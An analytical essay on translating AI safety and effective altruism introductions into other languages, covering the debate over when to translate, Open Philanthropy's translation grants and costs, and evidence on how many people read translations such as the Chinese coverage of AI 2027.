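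The software monitors more than 50 sources in English, Portuguese and Spanish, including mainstream newspapers, research organisations and specialist newsletters. Claude or ChatGPT selects, summarises and translates the most relevant stories, which go into six categories, such as safety, governance and social impact. The lead story depends on the language. In Portuguese it is the story that most affects Portugal, Brazil and Portuguese-speaking Africa, in Spanish the one that most affects the Spanish-speaking world, and in English the one that matters most globally.

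A Brazilian reader is more likely to open a briefing that begins with a Brazilian law than one that begins with a hearing in Washington. But the most important news about advanced AI often comes from the United States or China, and the Portuguese edition may put it below a less serious story. The order of stories also depends on a language model's judgement of what affects a region. Horizonte IA is still in beta and apparently has no human editor. Its builder is also developing Radar IA, a weekly briefing for non-technical readers that explains each story with an analogy from popular culture. Radar IA would be a good test of localization because an analogy to an American television series may need replacing for readers in Lisbon.

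Adding a topic can matter even when the materials aren't translated. Tōnui Collab, which is adapting Experience AI for New Zealand, has added discussions of how biased data affects the ways Māori use AI. Its director explains this in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Supporting AI education for 150,000 learners in Aotearoa New Zealand and Australia*.

Translating only part of a text is cheaper than translating all of it. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment by experts nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD, has a separate executive summary in Spanish, which may be all an official needs. A commenter on Todd's 2018 essay suggested translating just a title, a summary or a book's table of contents, so that readers could decide whether the rest was worth reading in machine translation.

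### Writing something new

The Spanish beginners' guide from Mérida was written locally rather than translated, although its topics come from a chapter of ARENA that teaches participants to build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. The students kept the subject, dropped the programming and mathematics, and explained the ideas in the order they had needed them. To show how a model divides words into pieces, they split the Spanish verb *tokenizar* into *token* and *izar*. They also advised other beginners not to try to learn every formula at the start.

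The guide is friendly and short, and its writers remember what confused them. It also contains mistakes that a specialist would have corrected. The students write that all AI models share the transformer architecture, the design behind modern language models, but many AI systems use other designs. They also describe a final "safety layer" that checks every answer before the user sees it. Some companies run such filters, but much of a chatbot's safe behaviour comes from how the company trained it. A reader could think that safety is a final filter, when much of the concern about advanced AI is that the system itself may have learned the wrong goals.

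*Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter* announces another local original, a conversational newsletter on safety, governance and responsible use of AI. Its writer was also fairly new to the field and wanted to learn by explaining it in Spanish. This is a common and sensible reason to start writing, but it means that local originals are often produced by people who are not the best able to check them. Abriola's university course in Buenos Aires is an exception. A translation of an expert-reviewed text may be less lively, but it starts with fewer errors.

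### Todd's case for waiting

In 2018, Todd set out the best-known argument against translating too soon. The argument was about effective altruism, and most of the examples came from China, where Todd had lived for almost a year.

The main worry was "lock-in", meaning that a first impression is hard to change. Many people in Britain and the United States still thought 80,000 Hours was mostly about earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), even though the organisation had often explained that this was usually not the best option. Old articles and websites also stay online for years, so a movement that introduces itself badly in a new language could harm its later work in that language. In China, there was also the risk of government censorship.

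Todd also thought that the ideas were very hard to translate. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, was very close to the name of a computer game. Sometimes the whole approach needed to change. A Chinese writer might quote Mozi, who argued for universal concern around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Advice to donate to charities in Africa would also make less sense in China, where such giving was rare and foreign non-profits could not raise funds.

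English materials were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to the movement, focused on charity and global health, but Todd and others had come to think that careers, policy and catastrophic risks mattered more. Translating the book would spread a view they no longer held, in places where they could still start afresh.

Finally, Todd argued that a few committed people were worth more than a large audience. For example, someone who put in ten times as much effort and worked ten times as effectively would have 100 times the impact, though these numbers are only illustrative. Todd therefore proposed that organisers begin with friends, existing members who speak the language, and small discussion groups. Once they had about 100 people, they could start writing materials and test them within the group. Public materials would come later, beginning with books and podcasts,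 and people who knew both the culture and the movement well would write new ones for local readers.

The advice depended on the language. Todd guessed that translating into French was fairly safe, though still probably worth delaying, and that translations into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

### Early mistakes in German

In a comment on the essay, Vollmer looked back on the early German work and strongly agreed with Todd. German speakers had come to see effective altruism as donating to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and this impression was hard to correct. Many also saw it as Singer's philosophy put into practice, and newspaper articles often quoted his controversial views on infanticide.

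Vollmer partly blamed the choice of texts. *Doing Good Better* and Singer's book on effective altruism were available in German, but much of the more advanced material was not. Journalists made things worse by repeatedly asking about donations, and members needed a lot of practice to steer interviews to other topics. Another commenter had called the German expansion the movement's most successful in a language other than English. Vollmer agreed that it might be, but thought the expansion could have gone much better.

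This is the best evidence for lock-in, because Vollmer had seen it happen, but it doesn't clearly support waiting. If the problem was that German readers had two introductory books and little else, translating more of the recent material might have helped. It is also hard to know how much of the damage came from the translations and how much from journalists who would have written about Singer anyway.

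### The case for translating now

David Moss replied to Todd that most of the essay was about mass publicity and had little to do with translation. Leaders of small groups wanted a few texts to discuss with their members and had no plan to advertise them. Todd answered that in practice people tended to translate a book or build a website and then share it widely. Moss also saw a tension in the argument, because someone who worries that a translated book will distort the ideas should worry even more about new texts by people with little connection to the original movement. The mistakes in the Mérida guide give this second point some support.

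An organiser from the Czech Republic offered the local group as a counterexample. The group had drawn people in with short media messages and a few translated articles, and had explained the rest at conferences. The organiser also argued that waiting has drawbacks, because able people lose interest or take other jobs. Todd replied that the Czech group had begun with people who already knew the English-language movement well, and that most members could probably read English. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a group with good links abroad does not need to wait long.

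Starting with personal contacts may work poorly in China. A Chinese commenter living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but had heard from missionary friends, about ten years earlier, that police closely monitored foreign religious groups and limited their meetings to fewer than 20 people. If officials treated effective altruism similarly, small meetings could be riskier than carefully translated texts.

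Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy made the most positive case in 2022, suggesting that translators think of themselves as miniature copies of the author. Rose's example was Nate Soares's essay "On Caring", for which Rose knew of no French translation. Rose argued that someone who made one would probably reach fewer readers than Soares had, but would produce a fraction of the same effect without having to be as good a writer.

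Translators also know which essays succeeded. If one essay in ten turns out well, an author has to write ten to produce it, while a translator can translate just the good one. Rose admitted that the comparison leaves things out, since somebody still has to bring the translation to readers. But those readers are less likely to come across the same ideas elsewhere, so reaching each of them may matter more. The argument also assumes that an essay that worked for Americans will work for the French, which Todd doubted.

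Rose agreed with Todd that translations should be good and accompanied by local outreach, and that some languages called for political caution. But Rose thought most languages were much less risky and saw no reason to keep delaying translations into French, Spanish or Japanese. They disagreed most over Japanese, which Todd had put among the four languages that should wait longest. By March 2023, Open Philanthropy especially wanted more translations in three languages, including Japanese. Russian and Arabic were also on its list, but Chinese was not.

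Publishing nothing in a language also leaves other people to introduce the subject there. Pilz argued in 2022 that good texts in the local language make hostile or inaccurate press coverage less likely and give people something to refer to when it appears. Pilz thought that a German who searched the web for "longtermism" at the time would find no good description of it. Lock-in can therefore be a reason to hurry, because the first account people read may be a critic's.

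Todd later moved closer to Rose's position. In a comment on the original essay, Todd wrote that the essay might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that effective altruism was now better placed to expand. Todd still thought it best to build a capable team of native speakers and then invest heavily in it, instead of paying for scattered translations.

### Applying the arguments to AI safety

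Todd's warning about dated texts applies even more strongly to AI than to effective altruism, but the argument for a fresh start is weaker. Effective altruism was unknown in most countries in 2018, so its supporters could often decide when to introduce it. Newspapers around the world already cover AI, and readers form opinions about its dangers whether or not anyone translates a careful introduction.

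Schools are also giving the term "AI safety" a different meaning. Experience AI's *AI Safety* unit covers data privacy, misinformation and deepfakes, but does not appear to discuss losing control of advanced systems. The unit is called *Siguranța AI* in Romanian and *AI ohutus* in Estonian, both reasonable translations. The lessons are useful, but a pupil who learns the term at 12 may later assume that an article about AI safety is about fake videos. A local group that spends several years choosing its terms may find that teachers have already taught people to understand them differently.

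## Who pays

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of the translation funding for which amounts have been published. Publishers, universities and volunteers have also paid for or donated a lot of work, but they rarely say what it was worth, so the published figures probably overstate Open Philanthropy's share.

### Open Philanthropy's translation programme

Rose and Waldmann published the call for translators on 23 August 2022. Applicants initially had to commit at least five hours a week. Seven months later, in March 2023, Open Philanthropy raised the minimum to 20 hours, which excluded students who could spare only one evening a week.

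By 7 November 2023 Open Philanthropy had made around 40 grants totalling about $950,000, or roughly $24,000 each. It then stopped funding part-time work because its team had limited capacity. Forty small grants take a lot of work to assess, and the staff presumably couldn't read most of the languages. Open Philanthropy now wanted applicants who would work on translation full-time for at least half a year and set up an organisation to hire translators and check their work, rather than mostly translate themselves.

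Open Philanthropy put the running total at $1,545,047 in March 2024 and had raised it to about $1,766,000 by April 2025. The March 2024 total is nearly $600,000 higher than the November figure from four months earlier. Open Philanthropy may have approved some large grants in between, or the November figure may have left out grants to organisations.

| Language | Organisation funded | Individuals funded? |
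|---|---|---|
| French | Altruisme Efficace France | Yes |
| German | Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland | Yes |
| Japanese | EA Japan | Yes |
| Norwegian | Effektiv Altruisme Norge | No |
| Portuguese | De Cesaris Serviços Ltda | Yes |
| Vietnamese | Effective Altruism Việt Nam (added by April 2025) | No |
| Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Persian, Russian, Serbian, Spanish, Turkish | None | Yes |

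The list covers 15 languages but has no amounts, so it is impossible to tell how much went to Hindi, for example. There is no breakdown by subject either. The grants paid for translations about effective altruism, existential risk, rationality and related topics, so only part of the $1,766,000 went to AI safety.

### Tlön, Kurzgesagt and a German book

The largest known grant for translation alone went to Tlön, which publishes collections of translated essays. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists $653,072 for Tlön to translate and distribute material on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. The grant covers distribution as well as translation and may cover several languages, and it is unclear how much of it, if any, paid for Tlön's Spanish site. Dividing it by the site's roughly 650,000 translated words therefore does not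 give a reliable price per word. The result would be about a dollar, more than ten times what a professional translator might charge.

The contract with Kurzgesagt, the animation studio, was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* gives its value as €2,413,800, or about $2.65 million, over two years. The contract paid for new videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-term future and for translations of existing ones, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much was for translation. Open Philanthropy usually publishes its grants but not its contracts, so it may have paid for other translation work through unpublished contracts.

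A smaller grant had little to do with AI. Longterm Wiki's *Effektiv Spenden — German Translation of The Life You Can Save*, a grant database entry, records €26,000 in August 2022 to produce a German version of Peter Singer's book about giving to people in poverty and distribute it as a free ebook and audiobook.

| Amount | Purpose | Included in the $1,766,000? |
|---|---|---|
| About $950,000 | Around 40 part-time grants | Almost certainly |
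| $653,072 | Tlön | Probably not, as Tlön isn't a named recipient |
| $2,649,936 | Kurzgesagt's new videos and translations | Almost certainly not, as it was a separate contract |
| $25,458 | German version of Singer's book | Probably not, as Effektiv Spenden isn't a named recipient |

If the table is right, Open Philanthropy has committed about $2.44 million to translation, plus an unknown part of the Kurzgesagt contract. This is small for AI safety funding. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* mentions a single $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to a research organisation, more than 60 times as much.

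### A course translation with a published budget

*Translation of BlueDot Impact's AI alignment curriculum into Portuguese* has the most detailed budget. Marques, whom Open Philanthropy did not fund, asked donors on Manifund for $7,076 to $10,615 to translate about 177,000 words.

Marques began with the rates on ProZ, a website for professional translators, where English to Portuguese translation ran from seven to nine cents a word. Many experienced Brazilian translators charged only six, so Marques used that as the minimum. The plan was to correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch, so Marques set the price at 70% of the full rate, or between four and six cents a word, for two to three months' work.

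The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, turned down Marques's application and suggested Manifund. Marques also applied to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund but had not heard back when the translation was about 85% finished. Renan Araujo supported the project as a regrantor, someone who receives a budget from Manifund to award at their own discretion. Araujo had not read Marques's earlier translations but trusted the translator's experience and knowledge. Another person later made a small donation as a thank-you.

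Marques finished translating BlueDot's alignment course into Brazilian Portuguese in June 2024, with permission from BlueDot and, for most of the readings, from their authors. The course is now free on a local version of the 80,000 Hours website, alongside a governance course that Marques had already translated with Fernando Moreno. Few other groups seem to have translated a whole AI safety course, and this translation cost less than half the average grant in Open Philanthropy's programme.

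### Other AI safety funders

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on 327 grants, worth about $12.2 million, that the Long-Term Future Fund made between January 2022 and April 2023. None of the public grants seems to have been specifically for translation, though 52 grantees asked the fund to leave them out of the report. The fund had other ways to reach people outside English-speaking countries. It gave $24,800 for videos, writing, events and other outreach about AI alignment in France, and $54,962 for more people to work on AISafety.info, whose answers are in English.

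The fund also paid $72,827 for a two-day workshop to connect alignment researchers from the United States and Britain with AI researchers in Japan. The organisers planned to invite about 40 people, at a cost of around $1,800 each. This was roughly seven to ten times Marques's budget for a whole course. The fund manager who assessed the workshop was particularly keen to reach highly talented groups in Asia, where there had been very little outreach. Translations can reach far more people for the same money, but they don't introduce senior researchers in Japan to possible collaborators.

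Recent funding has mostly gone to AI safety in general. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 (about $140,000) in January 2025. The camps it supports teach mainly in English. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* is open to a wide range of projects, and a translation team could probably apply. It may help that Eli Rose, who started the translation programme, now leads Coefficient Giving's work on building the field of catastrophic risk reduction.

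*Funding*, a directory last updated in March 2026, lists two Schmidt Sciences programmes for technical research, one with grants of up to $5 million and the other with up to $1 million. It also lists the Long-Term Future Fund, a more realistic choice for a translator. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023 and was raising money for the 2026 round.

It is unclear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Future of Life Institute, two other funders of AI safety, has made grants for translation. The Future of Life Institute has published some of its own material in other languages. Rose's spreadsheet links to French, Russian and German versions of an introduction to existential risk on the institute's website.

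### Publishers, universities and the European Union

Commercial publishers pay to translate books they expect to sell. This is how *The Precipice* came out in Czech and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in at least seven languages. Authors' organisations then only have to pay for what the publishers leave out. MIRI was prepared to pay for translations of its book's online material, which at Marques's rates would cost between $6,000 and $18,000 per language. The actual cost would probably be higher, because MIRI wanted a second reader for each translation and professionals in Italy or the Netherlands are likely to charge more than those in Brazil.

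Universities mostly contribute staff time, rooms and academic credit. Segerie's seminar, for example, is part of a master's programme in Paris. A university that pays for teaching in the local language may still get a course with English readings, like Abriola's in Buenos Aires. Grants can also support the people who teach. Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)* records a grant of $205,000 from Open Philanthropy to the French non-profit whose AI safety unit Segerie led while teaching the seminar. The grant also covered work on biological risks and climate change.

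The European Union has paid for part of ML4Good. CeSIA lists one early camp as the first to receive money from Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education, training and youth, and Segerie describes ML4Good as funded by the European Commission. Neither gives an amount. English was the obvious language for the camp because participants came from several countries, so this kind of EU funding may do little to support translation.

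The camps are expensive compared with texts. Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told the interviewer Gaspar that a camp for about 20 people cost €30,000 on average, or around €1,500 per participant. Costs had ranged from about €22,000 to about €40,000 per camp. Staff were the biggest expense, followed by the venue, which was much cheaper in Brazil or Colombia than in Britain. ML4Good planned 12 camps that year, which would cost about €360,000 at the average price. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant would pay for only four or five.

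### Volunteers and small donors

Volunteers produced one of the largest early collections without a grant. *Translations*, the account of volunteer work in Portuguese, reports that a small team published almost 400 posts over seven years, most of them translations. The team valued its work at about $64,000, based on €0.13 a word, but this estimate leaves out a translated handbook and nearly all the editing. At the Brazilian rate that Marques used, the same translations would have cost less than half as much.

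Open Philanthropy approached the Portuguese team about funding, but the volunteers agreed that they didn't need it because they all intended to continue without pay. Over the years, however, the team had shrunk from seven translators to two. The remaining two still published every week, but they would have liked a more varied team, in which people could translate the subjects they knew best. Money might not have kept the other five, since some had moved to other effective altruism projects.

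AI Safety Türkiye runs entirely on volunteer work, and at least one translator offers free help in Spanish, Portuguese and French to organisations working on AI safety and other causes. A group that relies on volunteers can start without a grant, but it can't promise that anyone will update the text next year.

Small donations have brought in much less. Stampy's AI Safety Info, the team behind AISafety.info, asked for $40,000 to keep working for three or four months, and its appeal shows $395 raised. That would cover about two days at the team's spending rate of about $6,000 a month. The appeal is a poor test of whether people would pay for translation, because donors couldn't fund translation separately from the team's other plans.

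### How one funder affects languages and texts

Open Philanthropy was willing to consider most languages with more than five million speakers, which would exclude Latvian, for example. It also took political risk into account, which may be why no named recipient translates into Chinese. One reader of the 2022 call argued for Mandarin because influential people in China could help reduce the danger of an AI race. These two concerns might lead funders to opposite decisions about the same language.

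The choice of languages also depends on who applies. Another reader was surprised to see no Indian languages on the list of 13 that Open Philanthropy particularly wanted. Rose replied that applications for Hindi and other Indian languages were welcome, and Hindi later received a grant. Polish was on the original list but isn't among the languages funded, perhaps because nobody suitable applied. Open Philanthropy received so few applications for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese that it made a special appeal for them, and it eventually funded all three. Tlön also plans a Chinese collection, although it is unclear who is paying for it.

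The move to full-time teams probably affected small languages more than the list did. In 2022, a language's only interested translator could receive a part-time grant, but a year later it would have been hard to find a full team for that language. The same problem can arise even with a large language. Araujo would have expected Open Philanthropy to support Portuguese and wondered whether the obstacle was the lack of a big professional service for effective altruism translations. Open Philanthropy had funded a Portuguese company, or at least one working in Portuguese, but Marques still had to look elsewhere.

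Other funders were not always fully independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund's chair at the time, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records $7,783,000 from Open Philanthropy for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund to regrant. Bergal stressed that the Long-Term Future Fund's decisions did not predict Open Philanthropy's, and the fund was trying to become more independent. Still, if Open Philanthropy cut its spending, translators could lose several possible funders at once.

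The funder also influenced which texts people translated. Open Philanthropy expected to suggest specific pieces to successful applicants, based partly on which had attracted attention and which had influenced people, according to its survey. This is a sensible way to avoid translating weak essays, but most of the people surveyed had presumably found those essays in English. The method can't identify a text that would persuade someone in Hanoi but didn't interest American readers. It also favours older essays, because a recent introduction to AI risk has had less time to influence anyone.

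Volunteers who choose their own texts don't necessarily choose more texts about AI. The Portuguese team preferred introductions that took six to twelve minutes to read and covered many causes. It doubted that a few people could translate enough for someone to become an AI expert by reading only Portuguese, and thought that readers who wanted to go deeper could often read in English.

### What cheap machine translation changes

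Machine translation has almost removed the cost of a first draft. At the price Zouhar and colleagues paid, a draft of Marques's 177,000 words would cost about two dollars. Marques's budget was at least $7,000 because it included paying a person to correct the draft. Better drafts should reduce that work, but reading the English and Portuguese versions once each, at 200 words a minute, would still take about 30 hours.

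Some of the work beyond translating the main text is also hard to automate. Marques used ChatGPT, DeepL and Google for most of the course but translated most of the video subtitles by hand, because the English subtitles were badly put together. Marques also had to contact dozens of authors for permission.

Cheap drafts should make the choice of language depend less on grants. A volunteer can now produce a Latvian draft for a few dollars, and one person could build Horizonte IA, the automated news briefing described in *AI safety briefing in PT and ES*, in three languages. Small grants may now be best spent on paying a good editor for a few weeks or having specialists agree on a glossary. Open Philanthropy's requirement for full-time teams made sense when translating a large collection took months of paid work, but it is harder to justify when a part-time editor can check an existing draft.

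Distribution is still expensive because it depends on people. In 2023 Open Philanthropy described distribution as a desirable but optional part of a full-time translation project, though its grant to Tlön explicitly included it. An average ML4Good camp costs at least three times as much as Marques's translation, and most of that money pays for people. Marques and other Brazilian organisers had planned to use the translated course in an online programme, but the programme had not started when Marques finished the text.

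## How many people use the translations

No one seems to publish regular figures on how many people use translated introductions to AI safety. Most of the available counts come from people who checked a particular video or article once, and the best comparisons between languages are of material on other subjects.

### What to count

For many translations, a view count is the only figure available. It shows how often people opened the translation, and a reader who leaves after ten seconds may count the same as one who finishes. It also includes visits by the translator, proofreaders and people studying translations, which matters when the total is only about 100.

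Views per million speakers are a fairer way to compare languages than total views. A video with 50,000 views in Estonian, which has about a million speakers, has reached a much larger share of its possible audience than one with a million views in Spanish, which has around 500 million. The measure is still rough, because the people who most need a translation use the internet but don't read English comfortably, and Dutch has far fewer such people per million speakers than Polish.

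Completion is a better sign of interest, but usually only courses record it. AI Safety Collab, for example, reports a 54% completion rate but doesn't break it down by language.

Later steps, such as joining a course or changing jobs, matter most and are the hardest to trace. One of the few detailed records is for an English-language Kurzgesagt video about humanity's far future, which isn't AI safety material. When it had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to an article on the 80,000 Hours website and 85 of them had subscribed to the organisation's newsletter, or about one click per 1,300 views and one subscriber per 49,000. At the same rates, a translated video with 10,000 views would send seven or eight people to the article and probably add no newsletter subscribers, so a translation could work as well as the original and have no visible effect.

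What readers would have done without the translation also matters. A translator could ask them, as the German organisers of AI Safety Collab asked their participants, but people who read one essay and leave are unlikely to answer a survey.

### Why a low count can mislead

A translation may have few readers because few people saw a link to it. The early translations of BlueDot's course readings, for instance, were in shared folders, so a low reader count would not have measured demand.

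Other readers go to the English version. Someone in Amsterdam who finds both may prefer the original, and someone in Warsaw may open the English page and let the browser translate it. The owner's statistics then show a visit to the English page and none to the Polish one. Common analytics tools record visitors' browser language settings, so the owner can partly correct for this. A reader who asks a chatbot to summarise an essay in Korean may not appear in anyone's statistics.

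Counts from different years are also hard to compare. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, looked at 5,000 articles in eight major languages to find which topics were losing page views and whether the pattern was the same everywhere. Villa cautioned that page views are only one measure of Wikipedia's impact. A translated article may have fewer views than it had two years ago because readers are getting their answers elsewhere, even if the translation is no worse and the subject no less popular.

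### "AI 2027" in Chinese

The most detailed study of how an AI safety text reached people in another language is *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. It covers news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, mainly in the first few days after AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The study found only one full Chinese translation, attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5, which had 105 views. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 1,500 times as many.

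| Chinese item | Views | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Zhihu discussion | 155,480 | At least 36 answers to a question about the forecast |
| Subtitled podcast on the video site Bilibili | 844 | The first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the writers |
| Full translation | 105 | The whole scenario |
| Walkthrough on Bilibili | 105 | A summary that leaves out one of the two endings |
| Post on the website Juejin | 24 | A short, faithful retelling, presented as science fiction |
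| Article on Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | A summary and timeline with no mention of China's part |

The figures for the full translation and the walkthrough are identical, which is suspicious. This may be a coincidence, but the study could have counted the same work twice or copied a number to the wrong place. Either way, the translation clearly had a tiny audience at the time.

Chinese readers still heard about the scenario quickly. The article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, first appeared on WeChat less than a day after the English launch. Its writer worked from the English report and included some of its graphs. Most of the other items also linked to the English website or PDF, which people in China could open without special software. On Zhihu, people discussed the report in detail and referred to English-speaking researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and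 Ilya Sutskever. The study concludes that the Zhihu users were probably reading the original. Some may have read only a Chinese summary, but 105 views of the translation can't account for a discussion of that size.

Ideas spread quickly this way, but whoever writes the first summary strongly influences what everyone else learns. *AI 2027* is largely about a race between the United States and China, and in the scenario Chinese spies steal an American AI model. The mainstream article removed every reference to China from its timeline. A blogger named Liu Wei kept much of the political material but left out the ending in which people keep some control, which made disaster seem inevitable. Several writers gave the length as 76 pages instead of 71, so they had probably copied from one another as well as from the English.

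A complete translation would have corrected these omissions for its readers, but it might also have put some people off. In many of the Zhihu comments, people complained that the report was biased against China. A reader of the study thought the repeated descriptions of China stealing AI models made the report sound like familiar hostility and distracted from its main argument. The reader would have preferred a scenario in which Chinese companies competed with good models of their own. A translator can't make that change and still call the result a translation, but someone writing an original piece for a local audience could.

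In Taiwan, *Business Weekly* summarized the scenario in a 24 April column that began with the American tariffs then in the news, described the lead writer's record of successful predictions, and argued that governments should not let the cost of the tariffs reduce spending on AI safety. Dutch and Spanish readers had also learned about the scenario from secondhand accounts, so Chinese censorship is not the only reason people rely on them.

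The lesson is to prepare a short, accurate summary in the main languages and give it to journalists on the day a text comes out. A full translation could follow for people who want to check the details. But the evidence comes mostly from the first days of one launch. There is no sign that anyone promoted the Chinese translation, which had 105 views, and a good one backed by a publisher or a popular website might draw more readers.

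### Comparing the same work in two languages

A fair comparison needs counts of the same thing from about the same date. The table lists the best candidates for this. For the two that are clearly about AI risk, only the English figures seem to be available.

| Work | AI safety material? | English | Translation | Translation compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt subscribers, late July 2026 | Mostly not | 25.4 million | 2.6 million (German) | 10% |
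| Kurzgesagt views per video, late July 2026 | Mostly not | 10.0 million | 2.0 million (German) | 20% |
| "AI for Everyone", people enrolled | No | 2,627,078 | 64,944 (Spanish) | 2.5% |
| Kurzgesagt's "AI Just Crossed the Terrifying Line", 1 November 2026 | Yes | 23.0 million views | No figure found | Unknown |
| Wikipedia's "AI alignment" | Yes | About 20,000 readers in a month | No figure found | Unknown |

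The Kurzgesagt figures come from two services that track YouTube channels, SubSub for English and OutlierKit for German. The German channel has a tenth of the English channel's subscribers and total views. It has published about half as many videos, so the average German video has about a fifth of the views of the average English one. The ratio for full videos may be somewhat lower, because the English average includes short clips, which probably have fewer views.

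Relative to the number of speakers, however, the German translation has slightly more subscribers than the English original. English has about 1.52 billion speakers, so the English channel has about 16,700 subscribers per million speakers. If German has around 130 million speakers, including people who learned it later, the German channel has about 20,000 per million.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a speaker. Counting only the 100 million or so people who use German every day would give a rate of 26,000. Many of the world's English speakers learned it as a second language and may rarely watch videos in it, which lowers the English rate. OutlierKit estimates that 13% of the English channel's viewers are in Germany, and some of them presumably subscribe to both channels. OutlierKit infers this figure from public information and has no access to YouTube's own data.

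German is also an unusually favourable case. Kurzgesagt is based in Munich, its German channel is over 12 years old, and a network run by Germany's public broadcasters helped fund it from 2017 until about the start of 2023. The Spanish channel had roughly as many subscribers as the German one in mid-2025, about two million, although Spanish has several times as many speakers. A new channel about AI safety would have neither that history nor that funding, so Kurzgesagt's German rate is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

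Most of these subscribers came for other subjects. In a sample of 120 recent videos from each channel, the most common subject was space on the German channel and the human body on the English one. OutlierKit put only seven of the English videos under AI and digital culture. The German channel's most popular video is about setting off every nuclear bomb at once. The English video on AI crossing a "terrifying line" had about two and a half times as many views as a typical recent one, so the subject can attract that channel's audience. Someone with access to the German, Spanish or Hindi channels could check whether the same is true there.

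Kurzgesagt advertises that it reaches more than 25 million people in nine languages. The English channel alone has that many subscribers, so the figure doesn't show how many people watch the translations.

Videos in languages other than English normally have smaller audiences. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) found that English videos from popular channels had a median of 298 likes and 47 comments, compared with 42 likes and six comments for videos in other languages. A translated explainer with a seventh of the English version's likes may therefore be doing about as well as other videos in its language, although these figures are old and most of the non-English videos were presumably originals rather than translations.

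### Wikipedia

Many newcomers find the English Wikipedia article on AI alignment through a search engine. Several AI safety researchers helped write it and tried to make it accessible to people without a technical background. *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, by one of the article's main contributors, reported about 20,000 unique readers in a month a few years ago. Wikipedia's public statistics count page views rather than individual readers, so the real number may have been lower.

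The same statistics cover every language edition, so a volunteer could compare the editions for the same month in a few minutes. The comparison would need some care, because the articles differ in length and quality and some aren't translations. The search described in *Translating everything with LLMs* found no article in Italian or Turkish, so people in Italy or Turkey who read about alignment on Wikipedia at that time were probably counted under another language.

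### A large course about AI

"AI for Everyone", taught by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, is a beginners' course about what AI can do and how organisations use it. It is one of the few introductions to AI with public enrolment figures in two languages, though it is not AI safety material. Coursera lists 64,944 people enrolled in the Spanish version, *IA Para Todos (Español)*, and 2,627,078 in the English version, *AI For Everyone*, which is about 40 English enrolments for every Spanish one. The English count is probably slightly older, so the real gap may be a little wider.

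The Spanish version has existed since at least June 2020, so it has had time to attract students. Spanish also has far more than a fortieth as many speakers as English. Either the Spanish version gets much less publicity or many Spanish speakers take the course in English, perhaps to practise their English or because employers recognise the English version. It isn't possible to tell from the enrolment figures which explanation is right.

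People who enrol in the Spanish course seem to be about as engaged as those who enrol in the English one. In both versions, around 0.7% of those enrolled had rated the instructor. The Spanish course had 1,188 reviews, or 1.8 for every 100 people enrolled, and the English course had 2.1 per 100 when Coursera listed its enrolment as 2,555,752. Satisfaction was also similar, at 99% for Spanish and 97% for English. These figures can't replace a completion rate, because people who leave ratings have usually liked a course enough to stay for a while. But they suggest that the Spanish version's main problem is getting people to enrol.

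Online course organisers could measure the effect of language more directly by randomly assigning bilingual applicants to a Spanish or an English group, then comparing how many finished and how much they had learned. No AI safety course seems to have tried this. Such an experiment would still exclude people who can't follow the English version, who have the most to gain from a translation.

### Automatic dubbing

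Automatic dubbing has by far the largest audience of any kind of translation described here, though mostly for videos about subjects other than AI safety. YouTube reported that in December 2025 more than six million people a day watched at least ten minutes of auto-dubbed video. This figure is more informative than a count of views because ten minutes is long enough to follow much of an argument. But YouTube doesn't break the figure down by subject or language, and some of those viewers were watching foreign videos dubbed into English. If one in 10,000 was watching something about AI safety, that would be about 600 people a day, but the actual share could be much higher or lower.

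YouTube channel owners can filter a video's statistics by audio track to see how it performs in each language. The *AI 2027* video by AI in Context has passed ten million views, so even a small share in Spanish or Hindi could exceed the audience of most translated essays. 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, could publish that share without translating anything, and it would be one of the first real figures for AI safety videos in other languages.

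### Is English enough?

Some people doubt that translations add much, because most people who become seriously interested can read English. A Brazilian member of the effective altruism movement raised this doubt when discussing a plan to translate *The Precipice* into Portuguese. A few 80,000 Hours articles were already in Portuguese, but most of the Brazilian members this person knew had come across the ideas in English, often while studying abroad.

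This observation is useful evidence about who joins, but less useful evidence about who might have joined. Someone who couldn't read English had little chance of finding the movement when only a few articles were in Portuguese. Brazilians who study abroad are also more likely than others to meet members and to read English easily. The observation was about effective altruism in general and was based on one person's acquaintances instead of a survey.

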